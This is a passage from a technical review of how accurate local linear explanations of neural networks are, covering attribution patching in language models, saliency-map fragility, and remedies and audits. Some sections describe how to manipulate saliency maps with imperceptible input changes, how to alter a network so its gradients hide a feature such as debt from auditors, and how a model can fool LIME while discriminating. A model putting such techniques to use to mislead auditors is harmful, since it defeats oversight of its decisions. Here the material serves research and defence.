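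The evidence for cancellation is less complete. Of three neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop also helped less over a set of prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The test measures only how well a method ranks the components, so it would not reveal whether every estimate was 34 times too small.

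### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to the same problem. They score the connections between components, with the aim of finding a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough for some task. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, L is the loss, and a and a′ are the activations that a connection carries, its score is

(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)),

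where k runs from 1 to m and the gradient is taken at the input of the receiving component. They use m = 5. On the softmax example, averaging the derivative at five such points gives an estimate of −0.70, much closer to −0.995 than the tangent's −0.03.

Averaging also makes it possible to use measures whose gradient is zero in the unpatched model but not at the blended inputs. A natural choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It reaches its minimum of zero in the unpatched model, so its gradient there is also zero, and attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero.

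Hanna and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, using six tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with those from the contrasting prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits from the averaged gradients did at least as well as those from attribution patching, although circuits from exact patching sometimes did better than both.

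This is only indirect evidence about the linear estimate. The blends change every activation in the model at once, whereas patching a connection changes only one, so completeness does not guarantee that the average matches the exact effect. A circuit also depends on how its parts work together, which even accurate individual effects do not show.

### How accurate the estimates are in newer models

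Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the estimates directly in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest exact effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of exact effects. They also tried adding the next term of the Taylor series,

½·δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For large changes, they split δ into smaller steps and applied the correction at each. The table gives the errors for some of their tests. "Names" stands for the task of working out who received something, and "years" for choosing an end date later than a start date.

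| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On factual questions, attribution patching may be only slightly better than estimating zero for every component, which would give an error of at most about 100% on this measure, and probably less. In these tests, the contrasting prompt had a random token in one position, which may be a harsher change than a meaningful alternative.

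The correction works on names and years but barely helps with facts. The corrected estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so an error that stays near 50% after five steps must come from something those steps miss, such as a very abrupt change along the way. In the softmax example, one correction at s = 6 moves the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.12, because the curvature is small there too, while five corrected steps give −0.98.

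Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. One attention head in GPT-2 had a score of 1.32. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, although its exact effect ranked 7th, and the correction moved it to 12th.

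The correction is more useful for understanding the error than for saving computation. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching it exactly takes a single forward pass.

A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses exact patches instead. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of neurons exactly, adds the median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and spends the rest of its budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, it had 17% to 26% less error than spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. The remaining errors added up to about 1% of the total effects. The gains in Qwen3-32B were 14% to 18%.

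These results suggest that attribution patching can be very accurate for single neurons. On verb agreement, running exact patches for the 32 neurons with the largest estimates, out of 14,336 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, was enough to reduce the total error to 1%. The names task needed exact patches for 2,416 neurons, and factual completion for 5,664. The 1% figure isn't comparable with the percentages in the table, which cover only the five largest effects and include attention heads, whose activations can change more than a neuron's.

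Averaging the estimates over many prompts may not remove the error, because a component's errors often have the same sign across prompts. On factual completion, a correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on the names task the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of them. The exact measurements came mostly from prompts where the component had a large estimate, which Zhang and colleagues think biased the correction.

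Estimates can also correlate highly with exact effects and still have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares exact effects with attribution patching estimates in two models that control robots from camera images and written commands. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, the other model, changing the directions in a command had a negative exact effect, but its estimated effect was the largest positive one of any change tested. For other changes to the command, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

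*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small retrained to work without layer normalisation than in the original model. Removing normalisation could have improved accuracy, because normalisation rescales a vector by the spread of its own entries and is therefore nonlinear. However, the comparison used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, where the estimates were already known to be poor.

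A single layer is easier to approximate for small changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a layer's tangent approximation had an error of about 5% when the change was less than a tenth the size of the activation vector. The error should keep shrinking as the change does, so a steady 5% may partly reflect something else, such as rounding. Patching often replaces the whole vector and passes the change through many layers, so this figure doesn't apply to attribution patching.

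### A matrix that reproduces the output at one input

The title of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) seems to contradict these errors. Golden builds a matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final output vector. Golden does this for several families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

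The construction relies on being able to write each operation in these models as A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. Golden runs the model on a sentence x*, fixes every A at its value for that sentence, and differentiates what remains:

1. In normalisation, the number that divides the vector becomes a constant.
2. In attention, the weights become constants, and only the vectors that they average can vary.
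3. In the activation functions, the nonlinear factor becomes a constant.

For example, the Swish activation function is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2, the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is 0.881, so freezing it gives the map 0.881·x. This map equals Swish at x = 2, where both are 1.76, but Swish has a slope of 1.09 there because the factor also rises with x. If x increases to 2.1, the frozen map rises by 0.088, while Swish rises by 0.109, the same as its tangent to three decimal places.

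The reproduction at the chosen input is as exact as the computer's arithmetic allows. Golden reports relative errors of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. Both versions contrast this with the ordinary matrix of derivatives, which doesn't reproduce the output when multiplied by the embeddings. That comparison leaves out the tangent's intercept, and with the intercept included, the tangent is also exact at x*.

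Many other matrices would also be exact at that one point. Golden's matrix is more informative than an arbitrary one because it keeps the attention weights and other factors that the model computed, but it still depends on what one chooses to freeze. For example, consider a unit that computes Swish(x₁)·x₂, a simple case of the gated units in Llama 3. At (2, 3) its output is 5.28. Golden's rule freezes Swish(x₁) and gives the weights (0, 1.76). Freezing x₂ and the nonlinear factor of Swish instead gives (2.64, 0). Both maps reproduce the output exactly, but the first attributes all of it to x₂ and the second attributes all of it to x₁. The gradient is (3.27, 1.76), so a small increase in either input raises the output.

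Similarly, the frozen-attention matrix omits any effect a word has on the output by changing how much the model attends to other words, because it holds the attention weights fixed. Kramár and colleagues found important components among the queries and keys that determine those weights.

Golden does not claim that the matrix is accurate for nearby inputs. In the first version, Golden writes that the matrix would be "extremely different" a short distance away, and in the revised version calls the model "pointwise" linear. The reconstruction errors apply only to the input used to build the matrix, so they are not evidence that it is accurate for nearby inputs.

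The matrices may still contain useful information about the sentence. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that their main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a pilot experiment, he took a matrix from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into Qwen 3 8B's activations for other texts. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the matrix can steer the model's continuations of other texts towards a concept, but not that it predicts how the model would continue them without the intervention.

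Golden also argues that local accuracy matters less for language models, since their inputs are always tokens, never points between them. That is true of the inputs, but someone who asks how the prediction would change if "bridge" became "tunnel" needs a surrogate that is accurate at the embedding of "tunnel", which is usually outside any small ball around the embedding of "bridge". For a single replacement like this, running the model on the new sentence is simpler.

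## How small input changes and altered networks change the map

A surrogate can be accurate at one input and useless at the next, because a network's output can stay nearly constant while its gradient turns. The rippled function from earlier shows this if the ripple runs along a second feature:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.001·sin(3000x₂).

At (1, 0) the value is 1 and the gradient is (1, 3). Raising x₂ by 0.00105, half the length of a ripple, brings the value back to exactly 1, never exceeding 1.001 on the way, but turns the gradient by 143 degrees to (1, −3). Both gradients are correct and give an accurate linear model of a tiny region. Along x₂, the error of the linear model at (1, 0) stays below a tenth of the actual change only up to a distance of about 0.00025. At a distance of 0.1, the model predicts a rise of 0.3, while the true change is at most 0.001.

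Two nearby inputs with very different gradients can't both have a large radius. Suppose the inputs are a distance d apart, their gradients differ by a vector of length Δ, and each surrogate has an error of at most e within radius R. Both balls contain a smaller ball of radius R − d/2 around the midpoint. Somewhere in it the surrogates disagree by at least Δ·(R − d/2), but they can't disagree by more than 2e if both are within e of the network. Therefore

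R ≤ d/2 + 2e/Δ.

With a tolerance of 0.001, this limits R to less than 0.0009 in the example. The limit applies to the smaller of the two radii, but it doesn't show which surrogate has that radius. At the crest of a ripple, the gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate built there is accurate to within 0.002 everywhere, although an input 0.0005 away has a gradient of (1, 3).

### Small changes to a photograph

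In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to a photograph that distort its saliency map without changing the predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly, and in their main examples they let each colour value change by at most 8 of its 256 levels. One attack lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels in the original map, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region. Each attack took 300 small steps. From the images that kept their label, they chose the one with the most distorted map. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives to guide this search, so they computed the steps with softened ReLUs and tested the resulting images on the original network.

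The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a correctly labelled truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, perhaps because most of its path lies far from the altered photograph.

Random changes matter more than adversarial ones to anyone who wants to state a radius, because they can occur without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. For a 224 by 224 image, this change has a Euclidean length of about 12. At that distance, a plain gradient's ranking of individual pixels is unreliable even in typical directions. Ghorbani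 and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so someone who only wants to know which part of a photograph matters can tolerate more noise than someone who wants the coefficients of a linear model.

Their explanation starts with the number of input values. Consider a score S = g(w·x), where w has length 1 and g is a smooth non-linear function. If the 150,528 weights are equal in size, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves w·x by 3.9. Changing the values by 0.01 with random signs typically moves it by only 0.01. A coordinated change too small to see can therefore move w·x past the bend in g, where the slope is quite different.

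The gradient of this one-unit model is always a multiple of w, so any change scales every entry by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its entries, which removes that factor and would leave the normalised map unchanged. The model therefore does not fully reproduce what the experiments show. Changing the pattern of a map takes at least two units with different weights, as in the two-ReLU network, where the second unit reverses the sign for x₁.

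A saliency map can change even when the score stays the same. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest, and found that the two could be close to perpendicular. This is not very surprising, because most pairs of directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it means that an attacker can change either the map or the score without much effect on the other.

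The maps before and after the change each correctly describe the network's sensitivity at their own input. They differ because that sensitivity changes quickly between the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from this difference that gradient methods are broken.

### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map of one photograph match a target of their choice. Writing h for the map, h* for the target and f for the network's outputs, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

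‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the outputs for all classes close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. In one example, a photograph of a dog receives the map of a cat. In another, the map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

They attacked six explanation methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, on the image classifier VGG-16. For each method, they chose 100 photographs at random, used the map of another photograph as the target, and ran the search for a few thousand steps. No label changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, while the changes to the photographs were hardly visible. Results were comparable on three other convolutional networks.

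In a ReLU network, if the plain gradient changes, the image has left its linear region. The distance to an altered image with a different gradient is therefore an upper limit on the radius within which the original surrogate is exact. The surrogate may still be approximately right beyond that distance, because an attack can find a rare patch of unusual gradients within a ball where the outputs are almost linear. Measuring the error of both surrogates at increasing distances can show whether this has happened. If the patch is small, the altered image's surrogate should become inaccurate at a shorter distance than the original's.

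*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeated the attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs and reports that a new method kept more of the original evidence than plain gradients or integrated gradients did. The experiment confirms the effect, but again on a version of VGG-16, an old design. Results for one network may not carry over to another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured the instability of maps (higher is worse). VarGrad scored 0.86 on one vision transformer and 73.5 on another, although a handful of images with extreme values accounted for much of the second score.

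### Why curvature matters

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to geometry. All the inputs that give the network's output the same value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short walk along this surface turns the gradient a long way, the surface must bend sharply. For networks with softened ReLUs of sharpness β, they proved that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ λ·D ≤ β·C·D.

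D is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs, λ is the surface's largest curvature near them, and C depends on the network's weights. The change is the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

In the ripple example, an input that keeps its output at exactly 1 has to follow a winding curve. The two inputs are 0.00105 apart in a straight line but 0.0023 apart along the curve, and the largest curvature is 9,000. The bound on the change is therefore 21, which is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2. The actual change is 1.9. The curvature is more useful as a guide to scale. The gradient can turn substantially within a distance of about 1/λ, here 0.0001, so its direction isn't reliable much further out unless it is measured there.

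*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the plain gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear regions while the output barely changes. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its gradients have a maximum length, and the plain gradient cannot change by more than twice that length. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it says that a small change to the input can alter the map by an arbitrarily large amount.

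### Networks altered to give a different map

Someone who controls the network can alter its maps without changing any input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why. If real data lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all inputs, a function's values on that surface don't determine its derivatives perpendicular to it. One can therefore change a network's gradients while keeping its outputs on ordinary data the same.

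Suppose our lender also records each applicant's monthly repayment, x₃, and that it always equals a tenth of the debt. The approve logit is 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), so for the applicant with income 2 and debt 1, the gradient is (2, −4, 0). Adding 4·(x₂ − 10x₃) to the logit changes no decisions, because the added term is zero for every real applicant. But the gradient becomes (2, 0, −40), so debt no longer appears in the map.

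Stating the radius within which a surrogate is accurate does not protect against this kind of alteration. The new surrogate is exact out to 0.45, the same distance as the old one, because the added term is linear. It also correctly predicts that the altered network ignores a change in debt alone. But no real applicant can change the debt alone. If debt rises by 1, the repayment rises by 0.1, and both surrogates predict that the output falls by 4. Comparing the original and altered networks' outputs on past applicants would not reveal the alteration. An auditor who suspects one should multiply the gradient by realistic changes before interpreting its separate entries.

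Methods that query the network instead of using its derivatives have the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack on LIME in which a model makes discriminatory decisions about real people but not about the artificial copies LIME uses to build its surrogate.

### Smoothing the map of a finished network

The simplest defence is to change how the map is computed without changing the network itself. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced a trained network's ReLUs with softened versions only when computing the map, and found that a sharpness β of around 1 worked well. For a manipulated photograph, lowering β recovered the original map. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but in their tests this was much harder for both methods.

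Softening and SmoothGrad are closely related. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softening a single ReLU unit gives exactly its average gradient under random noise with a nearly Gaussian distribution. For deeper networks, they found only that the two methods' maps looked similar. Softening takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input.

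The drawback, as with SmoothGrad, is that the map describes a different function. With β = 10, the softened two-ReLU network has a gradient of (0.99, 1.00) at the input (1, 1), close to the original network's gradient of (1, 1). With β = 1, the gradient is (−0.02, 0.73), so x₁ almost disappears from the map. The right β depends on the size of the numbers inside the network, so a value that suits VGG-16 can be far too low for another network.

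Researchers disagree on whether smoothing makes a map less faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, cites some work in which averaging drastically reduced faithfulness and other work in which averaging was guaranteed to increase faithfulness under some assumptions. Much of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) distinguishes measures that compare a map with the network's gradients from measures that compare a linear model's outputs with the network's outputs. For the ripple, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.001 gives weights of about (1, 0.03). This map does poorly on the first kind of measure at (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 3), but it does much better than the gradient on the second kind for any change larger than a ripple.

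Smoothing can also make a map worse at ranking pixels. Myana and colleagues restored the pixels of a photograph in order of their attribution and measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered. Of the six methods they compared, SmoothGrad had the lowest score on all six networks. On ResNet101 it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for integrated gradients. They did not test plain gradients, so these figures don't show how much of the low score is due to the averaging itself. Restoring pixels also changes the input a lot, which favours methods that multiply by the input. Their own entropy-regularised method avoided this problem with ranking and was on average about 47 times more stable than the next best.

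### Training a network with less curvature

A more ambitious remedy is to train a network whose gradient changes slowly in the first place. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, began by changing the measure. A network with short gradients usually has small second derivatives too, so it can look more linear simply because its output changes less. They therefore divide the size of the second derivatives by the length of the gradient:

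normalised curvature = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant).

Doubling the function leaves this measure almost unchanged. They also proved that the normalised curvature of a whole network is bounded by a sum over its layers, in which each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to that point. This suggested a design in three parts:

1. Replace each ReLU with a softened one that outputs 0 at zero, make its sharpness β trainable, and penalise high values.
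2. Rescale the weights of the other layers so that none of them can stretch a change in its input.
3. Limit how much batch normalisation can stretch a change, and penalise that limit as well.

Srinivas and colleagues compared this design with other kinds of training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an 18-layer residual network. They used the gradients of the loss.

| Training | Accuracy | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Seconds per pass over the data |
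|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 19.7 | 270.9 | 100 |
| Softened ReLUs with weight decay | 77.4% | 18.1 | 70.4 | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 77.3% | 22.0 | 69.5 | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.2% | 8.9 | 89.5 | 270 |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 25.3 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 63.8 | 500 |

The combined method reduced curvature by a factor of about 11 with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the gradient penalty, the new design did barely better than ordinary softened ReLUs, which took no extra time.

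Over a short distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r times the normalised curvature, measured as a fraction of the gradient's length. With the curvatures above, the gradient could change by 10% in the worst direction within a distance of 0.0004 for the standard network and 0.004 for the combined method. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the second distance is one grey level in a single colour value. Under random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature networks were about ten times more stable than those of the standard network. Even so, their linear surrogates are not guaranteed to hold for changes large enough for a person to notice. Srinivas and colleagues did not apply the design to attention layers, so the results don't cover transformers.

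Lee and colleagues tried to enlarge the linear regions of ReLU networks directly. With z again standing for the number that enters a unit's ReLU, they added to the training loss, for each of the units with the largest penalties,

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

The method rewards units that are far from zero and change slowly, because the input must move further before they switch on or off. On MNIST, it made the radius about 10 times larger at the same accuracy, and about 30 times larger when accuracy fell by one percentage point. Ten times the earlier median of 0.0006 is still less than two grey levels in one pixel. With the larger regions, some visually similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, fell in the same region and so shared one linear model.

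The gains were much smaller in a realistic network. In an 18-layer residual network, the median change in the gradient fell by only about 6%, both at random nearby points and at the worst points found, with no loss of accuracy.

To make networks resist attacks on the label, Qin and colleagues penalised the error of the tangent to the loss at the worst nearby point they could find, and also the change that the tangent predicts there. On ImageNet, this was five times faster than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 86.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 51.1% under the strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255. This is a large drop in accuracy on unaltered images, since ordinary training usually takes networks of this kind above 95%. Srinivas and colleagues found a much smaller drop for adversarial training because they trained against changes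 with a Euclidean length of only 0.1, whereas the limit that Qin and colleagues used allows a length of up to 1.7.

Making the loss linear does not necessarily make the logits linear. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits swings between 10 and 20 near some image. The loss stays below 0.00005 throughout, so the swings barely affect a penalty on the loss, but a map of the logit difference could change completely. Anyone who publishes logit maps for a network trained this way should measure the radius again for the logits.

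### Training for accurate explanations

One can penalise the error of the explanation itself instead of penalising curvature everywhere. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) adds a term to the training loss that rewards networks with accurate local surrogates. According to the paper, this made explanations more faithful and stable and slightly improved accuracy. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), a workshop version, reports that fidelity improved by at least 25% on several tabular datasets and a medical task.

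In the full paper, people also used the explanations to try to reach a target prediction. Most of those who preferred the regularised network said its predicted changes matched the actual ones. Some preferred the ordinary network because it made the task easier. The paper suggests that they benefited from its inaccurate explanations, since the prediction sometimes jumped into the target range by chance. A person's success at a task using a map is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate.

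*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) applies the idea to networks that produce a separate set of linear weights for each input and use them to make the prediction. These weights reproduce the output at that input by construction, like Golden's matrices for language models, but they need not work for its neighbours. The proposed penalty is

(1/K)·Σₖ (f(x̃ₖ) − w(x)·x̃ₖ − b(x))²,

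where x̃₁ to x̃_K are artificial neighbours of a training example x, and w(x) and b(x) are the weights and intercept that the network produced for x. This is the local error of the surrogate, so the training optimises what a reader would want to test. The paper claims that the penalty guarantees realistic weights, which is too strong. A low average error on neighbours of the training data guarantees nothing about a new input, where someone still has to measure it.

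All of these methods make a new network easier to explain, but the new network's maps can't explain decisions that an older network made. The same is true of networks trained with softened ReLUs. Two networks with the same accuracy may still decide differently. If each is right 77% of the time, they can disagree on up to 46% of the images, which happens when they never make a mistake on the same one.

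*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) separates the two kinds of remedy by softening the ReLUs either before training, which produces a new network, or afterwards, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. It found that explicit penalties on curvature made training about four times slower. It recommends relying instead on the dynamics of ordinary training, which limit how sharply the loss curves as the network's weights change. The paper links this curvature to curvature with respect to the input.

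### Robust networks and readable maps

Adversarial training is the remedy that most visibly improves the maps. It trains the network on images altered to raise its loss. The trained network's gradients often trace the object's outlines, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this with a linear classifier. If the label is the sign of w·x, the saliency map is w, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. The paper also calls this quantity the alignment of the image with its map, because for an image of fixed length it is largest when w is parallel to x. A linear classifier that is hard to attack at x therefore has a map that resembles x.

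The alignment no longer equals the distance to the decision boundary when the classifier has an intercept. In the two-ReLU example at (1, 1), the decision depends on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The alignment is 1.41, but the boundary is only 0.35 away. Etmann and colleagues used the alignment and the intercept to derive an upper limit on the distance estimated from the network's tangent. Here the limit is 2.47, seven times the true distance.

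They then trained networks with different penalties on the length of the loss gradient, and attacked 1,000 images per network. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. The connection was weaker for individual images than for medians, and stronger in networks closer to linear.

Another explanation concerns sparse maps, in which most entries are close to zero. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the tangent to the loss rises by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, and such penalties tend to push small entries towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this effect and confirms in experiments that adversarial training reduces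 the sum.

A readable map isn't necessarily accurate under either explanation. If a linear classifier's weights look like noise, so does its map, yet the linear surrogate has no error at any distance from the input. Adversarial training often reduces curvature, as the CIFAR-100 results show, but a reader can't see curvature in the map. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In an image of a handwritten digit, the black background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to w·x, even if the network relies on that area being empty. A map that correctly highlighted the area would therefore have lower alignment than one that left it blank.

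## What someone without access to the network can learn from the map

Measuring a radius or an infidelity requires running the network on altered inputs, which a refused loan applicant can't do. She sees only her own application, the decision and perhaps a saliency map. A consumer group that collects thousands of such records can compare them, but it still can't find out what the network would have decided about an application that nobody submitted. The group may have too few similar applicants to notice if an explanation is false, and even a true explanation may reveal very little about how the network treats anyone else.

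### How many real inputs an explanation covers

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this situation. To estimate an explanation's local loss, the share of real inputs in its region that the surrogate labels differently from the network, the group needs applicants who fall inside that region. For an explanation at x with region R, the share of real inputs that do so is the local mass,

Λ(x) = P(x′ ∈ R),

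where x′ is a random input from the data distribution.

Suppose incomes in the lender's data are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and debts from 0 to 5. The applicant's linear model is exact within a ball of radius 0.45 around her point, (2, 1). This ball covers about 0.64 of the 50 units of area, so its local mass is 1.3%, or 13 of every 1,000 applicants. If the lender recorded eight more features, each spread evenly from 0 to 10, a ball of the same radius would have a local mass below one in a trillion.

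The locality of an explanation method is the smallest local mass it has at any input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also score the method overall by its explainability loss, the share of inputs whose local loss is at least a threshold γ. They prefer this to an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can have the same average loss.

If a saliency map comes without a radius, the region it covers is unspecified, so its local mass and local loss are undefined and an outsider can't check it. A provider that does state a radius has an incentive to choose a small one, because a linear model usually fits better on a smaller ball. There may be no ball that is both large enough to contain real data and small enough for a linear model to work.

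### The three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset for which no such ball exists around many of the inputs. The data are split equally among three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. Inputs on the inner and outer spheres are labeled positive, and inputs on the middle sphere are labeled negative. The gaps between the spheres are constants that depend on d.

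According to the theorem, every linear classifier mislabels at least 1/6 of the data in any ball around an input on the outer sphere, unless the ball's local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

A linear classifier divides space with a flat plane, but the layers of data are curved. Suppose the middle sphere has radius 1, the outer one has radius 1.01, and the input being explained is at the top of the outer sphere. Near the top, a horizontal plane can pass between the two layers. But about 8 degrees from the top, the outer sphere has curved down to the height of the middle sphere's top. A ball around the input that extends beyond this point contains points from both layers that no plane can separate perfectly.

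In two dimensions, 4.5% of the outer circle lies within 8 degrees of the top. In 20 dimensions, the corresponding patch covers about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the sphere's surface, because it is small in each of 19 directions along the surface and those small fractions multiply.

In a much larger ball, the three layers are so close together compared with their width that any plane cuts them in nearly the same place. About a third of the data on each side of the plane are negative, so the best classifier labels both sides positive and gets that third wrong. The theorem's lower figure of 1/6 allows for balls that contain unequal amounts of the three layers.

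The bound on the local mass falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions | Largest local mass if the loss is below 1/6 | Real inputs needed to expect one in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 19,683 |
| 20 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 billion |
| 100 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |

At d = 20, a group with a million records would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one in the ball around a given input.

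The result is about one artificial dataset, whose labels alternate between thin curved layers. Linear explanations can work much better on other data. For example, the lender's network approves an applicant when x₁ − 2x₂ is above −0.5, which is a flat boundary, and the surrogate at (2, 1) has exactly the same boundary. That surrogate predicts the label correctly for every possible applicant, so its region could be the whole input space, with a local mass of 1. Real data may also vary in far fewer directions than they have features, which makes neighbours more common than the number of features suggests.

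### Whether real saliency maps have a tiny local mass

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem as the three-spheres data. SmoothGrad's maps closely follow the outlines of the image they explain, and the two doubt that the implied linear classifier would work on almost any other natural image. They make a similar argument about LIME. For tabular data, the rule-based method Anchors looks for rules that cover as much data as possible. For images, it instead superimposes parts of the original on other pictures, and the results don't look like real photographs.

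These arguments rest on how the explanations look, and the paper doesn't measure the local mass of any explanation. A rough calculation supports the claim about SmoothGrad. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, two unrelated colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are about 137 apart. SmoothGrad's noisy copies at σ = 0.15 are only about 58 from the original. Few real photographs would lie within that distance of the original, apart from near-duplicates such as the next frame of a video.

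Anyone with a large collection of inputs could estimate the local mass, the fraction of inputs within the stated radius, by counting them, without using the network. If none of n random inputs falls within that radius, the local mass is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a million photographs, that bound is about three in a million.

### How much data an audit needs

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's audit, the auditor receives n random inputs, each with the network's label and an explanation that includes the region it covers. She uses these to estimate the explainability loss. She can't choose the inputs or ask for further labels.

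They prove that an audit is possible with enough data. Their auditor splits the inputs into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations of the first. The number of inputs that suffices, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²),

where λ is the locality, ε₁ is the relative error allowed in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final estimate. To distinguish a local loss of 5% from one of 15%, so that γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.5, the auditor needs roughly 400 inputs in each region. If every region holds at least 1.3% of applicants, as in the lender's example, about 32,000 records are enough. If the locality is 3⁻¹⁹, the formula gives more than 400 billion.

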